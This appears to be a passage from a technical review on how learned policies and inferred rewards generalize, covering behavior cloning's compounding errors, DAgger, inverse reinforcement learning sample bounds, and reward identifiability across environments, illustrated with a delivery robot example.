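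In that comparison, the model trained on less than 2 percent of the examples was far more robust. But the models also differ in size, design and pretraining, and the commercial models' training data may have included some of the test sets, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap in robustness.

Fine-tuning lowered Gemini's accuracy on the difficult sets by 11 points, from the 76.9 percent it had scored with only a few examples in its prompt, while raising its SNLI accuracy by 10 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 5 points on the difficult sets. This is worse than the fading that Andreassen and colleagues observed, since accuracy in the new settings actually fell. When Stacey and colleagues replaced some of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples with longer and more complex synthetic ones, Gemini's score on the difficult sets rose to 68.7 percent, with almost no change on SNLI.

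More examples can help a model stop relying on a misleading shortcut. In the usual inference datasets, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment," meaning the second sentence follows from the first. Predicting entailment from shared words works only half the time on the HANS test set. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones. One small model's HANS accuracy rose from 52 to 68 percent as its training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The training method adds paraphrases designed to weaken such shortcuts, so ordinary training might not produce the same gain.

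Liu and colleagues left *in-context learning* to future work. In this method, the examples go in the model's prompt and its weights don't change. Later comparisons with fine-tuning disagree:

- Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that the two generalized about equally well when they matched the models and the number of examples.
- Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that in-context learning could generalize more flexibly from the same data.
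- Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models on artificial languages with precisely defined grammars. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the grammar stayed the same. When some of the rules changed, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the most similar language.

Ghosh and colleagues blame much of the disagreement in this field on unequal comparisons, such as different model sizes or too little fine-tuning. The type of task also matters. In their tests on MultiNLI, fine-tuning did better out of distribution. In the artificial languages, at least, the method that learned more from the same examples had no advantage once the rules changed.

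More data can also make up for lower sample efficiency without making a model as robust. The 2026 paper *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares models that solve a problem through smaller subproblems with models that write out a single chain of reasoning. According to the paper, the recursive models can need fewer examples, but the others catch up in the training setting given enough data. The gap remains outside that setting, because seeing more of the problem at once can make a wrong rule simpler to describe than the right one.

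The most relevant evidence on parameter-efficient tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, concerns how to measure robustness. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models with one such technique, using at most 128 natural language inference examples. They used each model's accuracy in the training setting to predict its accuracy on new test sets, then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one test set also beat it on others. Sometimes it did, and sometimes the relation was reversed, depending on the model and the pair of test sets. One model fine-tuned on SNLI scored 86.0 percent on MultiNLI but 49.7 percent on another test set, where guessing would score 50. How robust a method appears may therefore depend on which test sets are used.

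## How many demonstrations do copying and reward inference need?

Copying and reward inference need about the same number of demonstrations when they choose from equally complex sets of policies. Reward inference needs fewer if the goal is simpler than the behavior that achieves it. It can also reduce the number needed by using knowledge of the environment, which copying ignores. These comparisons all concern the training environment, which for the delivery robot is the first building.

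### How copying errors add up

The bounds for a single turn don't cover a whole trip, because each decision affects which states come next. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the operator in a fraction ε of the states on the operator's own trips. One wrong turn may take the robot into a storeroom that no recorded trip passed through. The policy has no examples from there, so it may keep making mistakes until the trip ends.

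Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this *compounding error* can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a short version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the robot goes through the same states as the operator. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at step t of the operator's trips.
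2. A first mistake at step t can raise the cost of that step and every later one by at most 1 each. The total is T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). Since ε is the average of these error rates, this equals T²ε.

Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions on a trip, with a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each one. If every mistake affected only its own step, the robot would average 0.1 bad steps per trip. If it never recovers from a mistake, it averages about 4.9. On a trip of 200 decisions, these averages rise to 0.2 and about 19. The bound allows more, 10 bad steps on the shorter trip and 40 on the longer one, because it also covers policies that make most of their mistakes at the start.

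Another hundred trips along the usual route could lower ε but would include no examples from the storeroom. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a way to collect the missing examples. The robot drives with its current policy while the operator labels each state it reaches with the right action. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

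The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the robot itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the operator takes over right afterward. If the operator could always undo a wrong turn at a cost of 3, the bound for the 100-step trip would fall from 10 to 0.3. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, for example by sending the robot down a staircase, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

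Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used about one lap of labels per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied the expert often got stuck against one. DAgger's policy reached those positions during training and learned to get past the obstacles.

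DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the model's earlier output affects only one part of its next input, the predicted previous letter. It raised the share of characters recognized correctly from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. The handwriting data already included the correct letters, but in the two games DAgger needed an expert to label new states on request, and a fixed set of recordings cannot provide those labels.

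### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic bound seemed to show that copying was inherently wasteful on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it often isn't. They analyzed cloning with the log-probability objective that language models already use. For an operator who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

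lost reward ≤ 8R(ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and R is the most reward a trip can earn. The number of steps per trip doesn't appear in the formula. With a million policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,800 trips are enough to keep the expected loss below 0.05, whether each trip has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts trips instead of decisions. The robot's trip matches the operator's until their first disagreement, so the share of trips with a disagreement is the same whether the robot or the operator is driving. The robot loses at most R on each of those trips. The log-probabilities of the decisions in a trip add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so training in effect treats each trip as one example. The share of trips with a disagreement then shrinks in proportion to ln|Π|/n, as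 the error rate did for single turns.

The T²ε bound is still correct for a given ε. But a policy reaches it only if its mistakes are spread over many different trips, and those are the policies that training on whole trips rules out fastest.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **The class contains the operator's policy.** If it doesn't, the remaining error can again grow with the number of steps.
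- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step**, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T. DAgger can still help in that case.
- **The total reward has a fixed range.** If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the number of trips needed grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- **The operator is consistent.** If the operator chooses partly at random, the loss generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trips.

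Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this result for every class of policies, even if it can question the expert and knows the dynamics. But they constructed problems in which questioning the expert helps a great deal, for example because the expert's first move is very hard to copy but easy to correct afterward.

In their experiments, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the video game Beamrider, once they rescaled the rewards. The loss did rise with length in a language task of closing a series of brackets in the right order. In that task, the expert for longer sequences was more complex, so the class of policies had to grow.

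### Steering angles are harder to copy than turns

Counting the trips on which a policy disagrees with the operator is useful when the policy can match the operator exactly, as it can when choosing between left and right. If it chooses a steering angle instead, it will nearly always be off by a little, so almost every trip contains a disagreement and the count is no longer useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, when actions are continuous. They constructed a family of tasks for learners restricted to smooth policies with at most a fixed amount of random noise. For any such learner, some task in the family makes the error when the learned policy is run at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up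 to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

This happens even in environments where the effect of a disturbance fades quickly by itself. The learner faces two possible sets of dynamics, and the demonstrations do not show which is real. In each, the expert's corrections keep the system steady but would destabilize the other. Making no corrections would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates well on the expert's data therefore risks amplifying its own errors under one of the two sets of dynamics.

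In a simulation of such a task, ordinary cloning drifted badly. Two techniques common in robotics did better. One was a diffusion policy, whose randomness can vary with the state, and the other was *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. However, applying no control at all eventually did better than every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more exploratory demonstrations, rather than new training procedures, because of the impossibility result.

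The exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its loss did not grow with the length of the episode. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough. But for some tasks in unstable environments, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it.

The lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings and returns a policy of this simple kind, including IRL without further access to the environment. A learner that knew the dynamics, however, could reject every policy that would make the system unstable.

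### Matching what the operator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave one of the first IRL methods with a bound on the number of demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

For the robot, φ₁ might be 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, and φ₂ might be 1 when the robot touches a wall. The learner is given the features but not the weights.

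The expected reward of a policy is then the same weighted sum applied to its *feature expectations*, the expected total of each feature over a trip. These totals count a feature t steps ahead at γ^t of its value, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, two policies whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other earn rewards within ε of each other, whatever the weights are. So the robot can perform as well as the operator without knowing what the operator wants, as long as it matches the operator's feature totals:

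1. Average the feature totals over the recorded trips.
2. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
3. Find the weights under which the operator does better than every policy so far by the largest margin. If the first policy often hits walls and rarely reaches the dock, these weights will penalize walls and reward the dock.
4. Stop if the margin is at most ε. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

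At the end, some random mixture of the listed policies has feature totals within ε of the operator's. The weights may still be wrong, for example by rewarding the exit instead of the dock.

The number of trips that are enough is:

n ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a larger building needs no more trips if the features stay the same. The term ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible total reward. With 64 features, a permitted loss of 10 percent and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 100,000 trips.

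Abbeel and Ng's method needed far fewer demonstrations in practice. They tested it on a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 square regions, a few of which gave rewards. With one feature per region, the method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A simple copier, which repeated the expert's action in cells it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

This comparison favored reward inference because the method had an exact model of how each action moved the agent around the grid, and its 64 features matched the regions that determined the reward. Specifying in advance which regions had rewards further reduced the number of trips needed.

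Two other copiers learned a single rule for each region. They did better than the simple copier when there were few trips, because they had much less to learn. Using a smaller class of policies therefore made copying more efficient too, but these copiers never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region was too crude to represent the right policy.

### When reward inference and copying are the same

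Many later IRL methods, including GAIL, build on an objective that also gives the policy credit for randomness:

min over r of [ max over π of (expected reward of π under r + β × entropy of π) − average reward of the recorded trips under r ]

Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and β is a positive number that sets how much this counts. The learner works through the objective as follows:

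1. Propose a reward r.
2. Find the policy with the highest combined score for reward and entropy.
3. Subtract the reward that the operator's trips would have earned under r.
4. Change r to make this difference smaller, and repeat.

The entropy term gives each reward exactly one best policy, which chooses better actions more often. Without the term, the learner could set the reward to zero everywhere, which would make every policy optimal.

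Suppose a trip involves one turn, and the operator went left on nine trips out of ten. Give "left" a reward of θ and "right" a reward of 0, and set β = 1. The best policy for this reward goes left with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), and the quantity to minimize is ln(1 + e^θ) − 0.9θ. The minimum is at θ = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the robot goes left 90 percent of the time. Cloning also gives 90 percent. If we write the cloned policy's probability of going left as e^θ/(1 + e^θ), the average negative log-probability that cloning minimizes is the same formula.

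Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this equivalence holds far more generally. Reward inference over a class of rewards is equivalent to cloning over the policies that are optimal, with entropy included, for some reward in that class. With unlimited data, this is true in any environment. With a limited number of trips, it is true if the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

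When outcomes depend on chance, the two objectives are no longer equivalent on limited data, because the recorded trips may have been luckier than average. If a door is locked half the time but happened to be open on most of the recorded trips, those trips will have unusually high rewards. This luck directly affects the min-max objective, while the likelihood depends only on the operator's choices in the states they reached. The min-max objective is still easier to optimize in this case because it remains convex and so has no false minima, which the likelihood may have.

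Conversely, cloning over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is equivalent to reward inference in which each action's reward is β times its log-probability.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then worked out how fast the error in reward inference shrinks as demonstrations are added, when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. They measure how far the estimated weights are from the best ones, giving more weight to differences that affect behavior. They also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the operator's trips and the robot's, which is how much less likely the operator's trips are under the robot's policy than under the operator's own. Once the number of trips, n, passes a minimum, the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence compared with the best available policy both shrink in proportion to 1/n. Ten times as many trips therefore reduce both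 to about a tenth, whereas earlier results for IRL guaranteed only a 1/√n rate, which would reduce the error to about a third.

The result holds even if no reward in the class fully explains the operator. But it assumes that different weights lead to different behavior, so that the data can in principle identify the weights.

They also proved a lower bound. For large enough n, every estimator has some true weights for which its squared error is at least cβd/n with probability at least one half, where c is a constant. This holds even if the learner already knows roughly what the weights are. The lower bound matches the guarantee up to logarithmic factors if the dynamics are deterministic and the class contains the true reward. With random dynamics, there may be a gap between the two.

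### Where the savings come from

Cloning's error in reproducing the operator's trips also shrinks as d/n if the policy class contains the operator's policy and d features determine the log-probabilities of its actions. Inferring a goal therefore does not extract extra information from the trips, so if it needs fewer trips than cloning, there must be another reason.

Rewards can come from a simpler class than policies. Suppose it takes five weights to describe what the operator wants, but 200 to describe which turn to take at every junction. If the constants in the bounds are similar, cloning would need about 40 times as many trips for the same accuracy. Cloning can also have the advantage. An operator who always keeps to the right-hand wall has a simple policy, but the developer's reward features may include nothing about walls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend reward inference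 when a small reward class fits the expert and the policy is hard to describe directly. They recommend cloning when a small policy class fits the expert but no reward in the available class would produce that policy.

Reward inference can also need fewer demonstrations when the learner has access to the environment. To work out which policies are optimal for a reward, the learner has to know the environment's dynamics or explore them. With a map of the building, a robot that has inferred "reach the dock" can plan a route from a storeroom without having seen the operator start from one. It may also be able to ignore the operator's habits. If the true reward is in the class of rewards it considers, the robot can match the operator's performance without reproducing every detail of the trips.

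Practicing in the environment can take many steps, as it does for GAIL. Access to the environment also doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed, since Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies even to a learner that knows the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical, so how much either way of reducing demonstrations helps in a real IRL system remains to be measured.

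### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual argument for reward inference is that a reward is the most succinct description of a task. Abbeel and Ng call this a presupposition of reinforcement learning. This is plausible for the robot, since "reach the dock" is much shorter than a list of turns for every corridor. But with language models, the reward and policy networks are often the same size, so it isn't obvious that the reward would need less data.

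Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined this with preference data, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers can train a policy directly on these comparisons, or they can first train a reward model to predict which response people prefer and then train the policy on its scores. The second method usually works better, even though it uses no additional human judgments.

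Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward class and the policy class match. They then compared the routes on a summarization task, using the same starting model, human data and training algorithm (DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses). For the reward-model route, they generated 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. This policy still did clearly better than the one trained directly on the human data.

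Several explanations fit the results poorly. For example, nearly tripling the training data by adding prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the benefit came from having more generated examples. The explanation with the least evidence against it was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

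On this account, two networks of equal size can need different amounts of data. Training tends to find simple functions first, so the learner finds a simple reward quickly and then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This is like giving those policies a higher prior probability.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A learner can infer the reward just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing walls, but to learn the policy, it has to find out which direction is best in every cell.

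The succinctness argument holds for tasks where judging a result is simpler than producing it, if the training method exploits that simplicity. The evidence comes from a single summarization task and from comparisons rather than demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to apply to supervised fine-tuning. It does not show whether a succinct reward transfers to a new environment.

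### More information, worse driving

Counting demonstrations can be misleading if a policy predicts them well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well, but on the road it fails to start braking, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians.

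Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 of them. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the two frames where braking begins and ends, so it is 99.8 percent accurate. But it is wrong at least once on every drive that includes braking, so counting the drives that contain an error, as Foster and colleagues do, is safer than counting single wrong decisions.

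de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to what the policy could see in several standard control tasks and video games. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In use, those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never caught up. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert better and played worse.

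They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Lower is better in every row except distance. The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy with more information did worse on all three driving measures. The history helped it predict the recorded driver, much as ink marks helped the skin-cancer classifier, but stopped helping once the car's recent path depended on the policy's own mistakes.

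De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then finding out which subset works. This can be done by driving and observing the reward, or by asking the expert about states where the candidate policies disagree most. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger, because the queries only have to distinguish among a limited set of explanations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case in which the policy repeats the previous action, with a method that needs no access to the environment during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to steer the policy toward the relevant parts of the image.

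Reward models can also learn irrelevant cues, a problem called causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened to reward models learned from people's comparisons, even with large numbers of comparisons. Demonstrations that people designed to be instructive made learning more sample-efficient, but every method of collecting the comparisons was still prone to causal confusion.

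## When does an inferred reward carry over to a new environment?

An inferred reward is certain to carry over to a new environment only if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to good behavior there. Demonstrations from a single environment generally guarantee this only for environments with similar dynamics. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can guarantee it for any dynamics, but the proofs rely on strong assumptions about the demonstrator.

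### Different rewards, identical behavior

Even unlimited trips through one building don't fully determine the operator's reward function. In an endless task, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises every policy's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If trips can end, the constant matters because longer trips collect more of it. The reward in a place no trip can reach, such as a locked basement, also has no effect on behavior, so it could be anything.

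A less obvious reason is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyzed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the lobby has a potential of 10, every other room has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The robot gains 9 for entering the lobby and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the visit doesn't change the total.

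Over any whole trip, every potential also cancels except that of the starting state, s₀, so every policy's total reward falls by Φ(s₀) and the policies' ranking stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as "credit" that shaping assigns to each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, if trips can end, the usual convention is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, the robot could gain extra reward by choosing where to stop.

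Shaping in this form preserves the best policies whatever the dynamics are. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve them, apart from multiplying it by a positive number.

An inferred reward can fail to carry over when the learner represents it as a score for each state and action, as many IRL methods do. The learner then has to replace the next state's potential, Φ(s′), with its expected value under the training dynamics. The bonus for entering the lobby becomes a bonus for turning left at the third door, because that is the way to the lobby in the first building. If the lobby is elsewhere in the second building, the robot still gets the bonus for turning left, but the penalty for leaving the lobby no longer cancels it.

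### Two corridors

Suppose the robot must choose between corridor a, which leads to storeroom X, and corridor b, which leads to storeroom Y. The trip ends at the storeroom. The operator prefers a because people are working in b, and doesn't care which storeroom the robot reaches. The true reward is therefore 1 for a and 0 for b. An alternative reward gives 1 for a and 2 for b, but subtracts 2 for reaching Y.

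| | First building (a leads to X, b to Y) | Second building (a leads to Y, b to X) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | a: 1, b: 0 | a: 1, b: 0 |
| Alternative reward | a: 1, b: 2 − 2 = 0 | a: 1 − 2 = −1, b: 2 |

In the first building, the totals are the same, so the two rewards produce identical behavior and no number of trips there would reveal the mistake. In the second building, each corridor leads to the other storeroom. The true reward is still higher for a, but a robot that maximizes the alternative reward goes through the corridor where people are working.

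Let d be the extra reward for taking corridor a instead of b, and w the extra reward for ending in X instead of Y. The choice in the first building depends only on d + w, which is 1 for both rewards. The choice in the second building depends on d − w, which is 1 for the true reward (d = 1, w = 0) and −3 for the alternative (d = −1, w = 2). Raising the alternative's w and lowering its d by the same amount would make its error in d − w arbitrarily large without changing d + w.

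*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for rewards that can depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the training behavior perfectly can have any expected value. In the example, the training trips provide no evidence about taking corridor b and arriving at X, because that was impossible in the first building.

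### Adding a second environment

A few trips in the second building can provide the missing evidence. The identifiability theorems assume an *entropy-regularized* operator, who maximizes reward plus β times entropy, where β is the *temperature*. If β = 1 and one corridor has a reward higher by 1, the operator takes that corridor on about 73 percent of trips. If the operator takes corridor a at that rate in both buildings, the learner can infer that d + w = 1 and d − w = 1, so d = 1 and w = 0.

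Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when this succeeds in general. They started by describing every reward that would produce a given policy π in one environment:

r(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and P gives their probabilities. The function v assigns a number to each state, and any choice of v gives a reward that fits. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and this leaves the 100 values of v free.

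The operator may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and behavior in one environment doesn't show which. In a second environment, the same action can lead somewhere else. The true reward has to fit the formula in both environments, which gives a set of linear equations for the two versions of v. Cao and colleagues proved that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the dynamics differ enough for these equations to have only one solution, apart from constants. Watching a patient operator and an impatient one in the same building can also be enough, because they discount the future differently.

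Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave developers a way to check this condition. They wrote the equations as a matrix with two columns per state, one for each environment. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent constraints. With |S| states, the rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because a constant always remains undetermined. Two entropy-regularized experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix reaches this rank.

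In 100 tests with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always reached its full rank of 35. On a 100-cell grid, it was enough for the two environments to differ in how often the agent moved at random (20 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other).

However, the condition always fails if part of the state, such as the weather or stock prices, changes regardless of what the agent does. If daylight depends only on the time of day, a bonus for being in bright corridors adds the same amount to every policy's total, so observing any number of operators in any number of buildings would not reveal whether the true reward includes it. This becomes a problem only if the robot moves to a building where it can switch on the lights.

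Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment. Any reward that fits the first two experts will work in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushed the agent around. Four experts, each facing a different pattern of wind, did not determine the reward, but a fifth would not have narrowed it down further. The inferred reward produced the right policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

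Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward, but two experts facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 provided enough information for transfer to shocks of size 0.6. When they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the two experts' behavior determined it exactly.

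Restricting the rewards that the learner considers can therefore substitute for some of the variety in demonstrations, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. Some methods, including versions of adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL, consider only rewards that depend on the state. In the corridor example, such a method would have to attribute the operator's choices to a preference for storeroom X, and would send the robot down corridor b in the second building.

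### How different is different enough?

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each operator's policy exactly, but real learners must estimate it from a limited number of trips. Suppose the second building is the same as the first, except that each corridor leads to the other storeroom 5 percent of the time. The operator's choice there depends on d + 0.9w. Together with d + w, this is enough in principle to work out both d and w.

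But if the learner knows each sum only to within 0.05, its estimate of w can be off by as much as 1, enough to make the robot choose the wrong corridor in a building where the destinations are swapped. Even getting within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 7,800 trips per building. If the operator had demonstrated in the swapped building instead, about 20 trips in each building would have kept the error in w below 1.

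Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) constructed a more extreme case in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert prefers one of two states, but its actions have no effect on which state it reaches in the first environment and almost no effect in the second. The rank condition holds, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, because an expert with so little control acts nearly at random whatever its reward. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward steers toward the wrong state.

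On a graph of d against w, the rewards that fit one building form a straight line. The lines for two buildings cross at the true reward. With limited data, each line widens into a band, and the estimate can be anywhere the bands overlap. This overlap is a small square around the true reward when the bands cross at a right angle, and it stretches into a long sliver as they get closer to parallel.

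A real reward has many more dimensions, and the reward changes that leave behavior the same in a given environment form a space. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the spaces of two environments using *principal angles*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first is always zero here, because adding a constant to the reward preserves behavior in every environment. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

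Suppose that under the inferred reward, both experts come within e of the best possible performance in their own environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a policy trained on this reward then has a limited loss under any dynamics:

loss ≤ e / (c sin²(θ₂/2))

The constant c depends on the environment and the form of entropy. With everything else equal, the bound is about 66 times as high for an angle of 10 degrees as for 90 degrees, and about 6,600 times as high for 1 degree as for 90 degrees.

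They also derived a guarantee for demonstrations from a single environment, which limits the loss to the larger of two terms. The first is proportional to e, so more demonstrations can reduce it. The second is proportional to sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the training environment and the new one. This term depends on how much the dynamics changed and how widely the rewards under consideration differ, so once it is the larger term, more demonstrations don't improve the guarantee.

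In the experiments, two experts crossed a grid with wind blowing north for one and east for the other. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The inferred reward was then closer to the true one, as the theory predicts. It also transferred better, both to a grid with wind blowing south and to a windless grid where the actions had switched meanings.

The angles are more useful for comparing environments than for calculating how many trips an operator should record. For the usual form of entropy, the two-expert bound includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is nearly 17 million. The bounds are worst-case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how much tighter they could be. Villin and colleagues take the more practical approach of choosing the environments in which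 the expert demonstrates.

The 2024 results also assume that the number of states is finite and that every policy visits each state with at least some minimum probability. In their 2026 paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, and their error bounds in that paper don't assume a minimum visit probability.

### What the operator has to be like

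These theorems assume that the operator is entropy-regularized and has the same reward in every environment, and that the learner knows the operator's temperature. The operator's randomness helps the learner, because how often the operator takes the worse option indicates how much worse it is. An operator who always took corridor a would reveal only that d + w is positive. For the same reason, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees weaken as the expert becomes more consistent.

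If the temperature is unknown but the same in both buildings, the learner can still determine the reward up to its scale, which doesn't affect which route is best. But it can get the reward wrong if the temperature differs, for example because the operator is careful in one building and hurried in the other. Suppose hurry alone reduces their use of corridor a from 73 percent in the first building to 60 percent in the second. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 in both will calculate that d − w is about 0.4 and therefore that w is about 0.3, mistaking haste for a preference for storeroom X. People also make systematic errors that no temperature describes.

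### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

After settling on one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, a developer still has to estimate it from limited data and compute a policy for the new environment. The obvious approach is to do these one after the other. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared this "modular" approach with a "coupled" one that solves both problems at once.

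Their learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment. From the target environment, it has only records of what happened after various actions. These records contain no rewards and need not come from an expert. To choose among the rewards that fit, the developer fixes the average reward in each state under some reference behavior, called an anchor. In the corridor example, the developer would have to assume the rewards for reaching X and Y. If the developer made them equal, the learner would find the true reward, but if the developer made Y worse by 2, it would find the alternative. Coupling does not correct a wrong anchor, since both approaches give the same answer with unlimited data.

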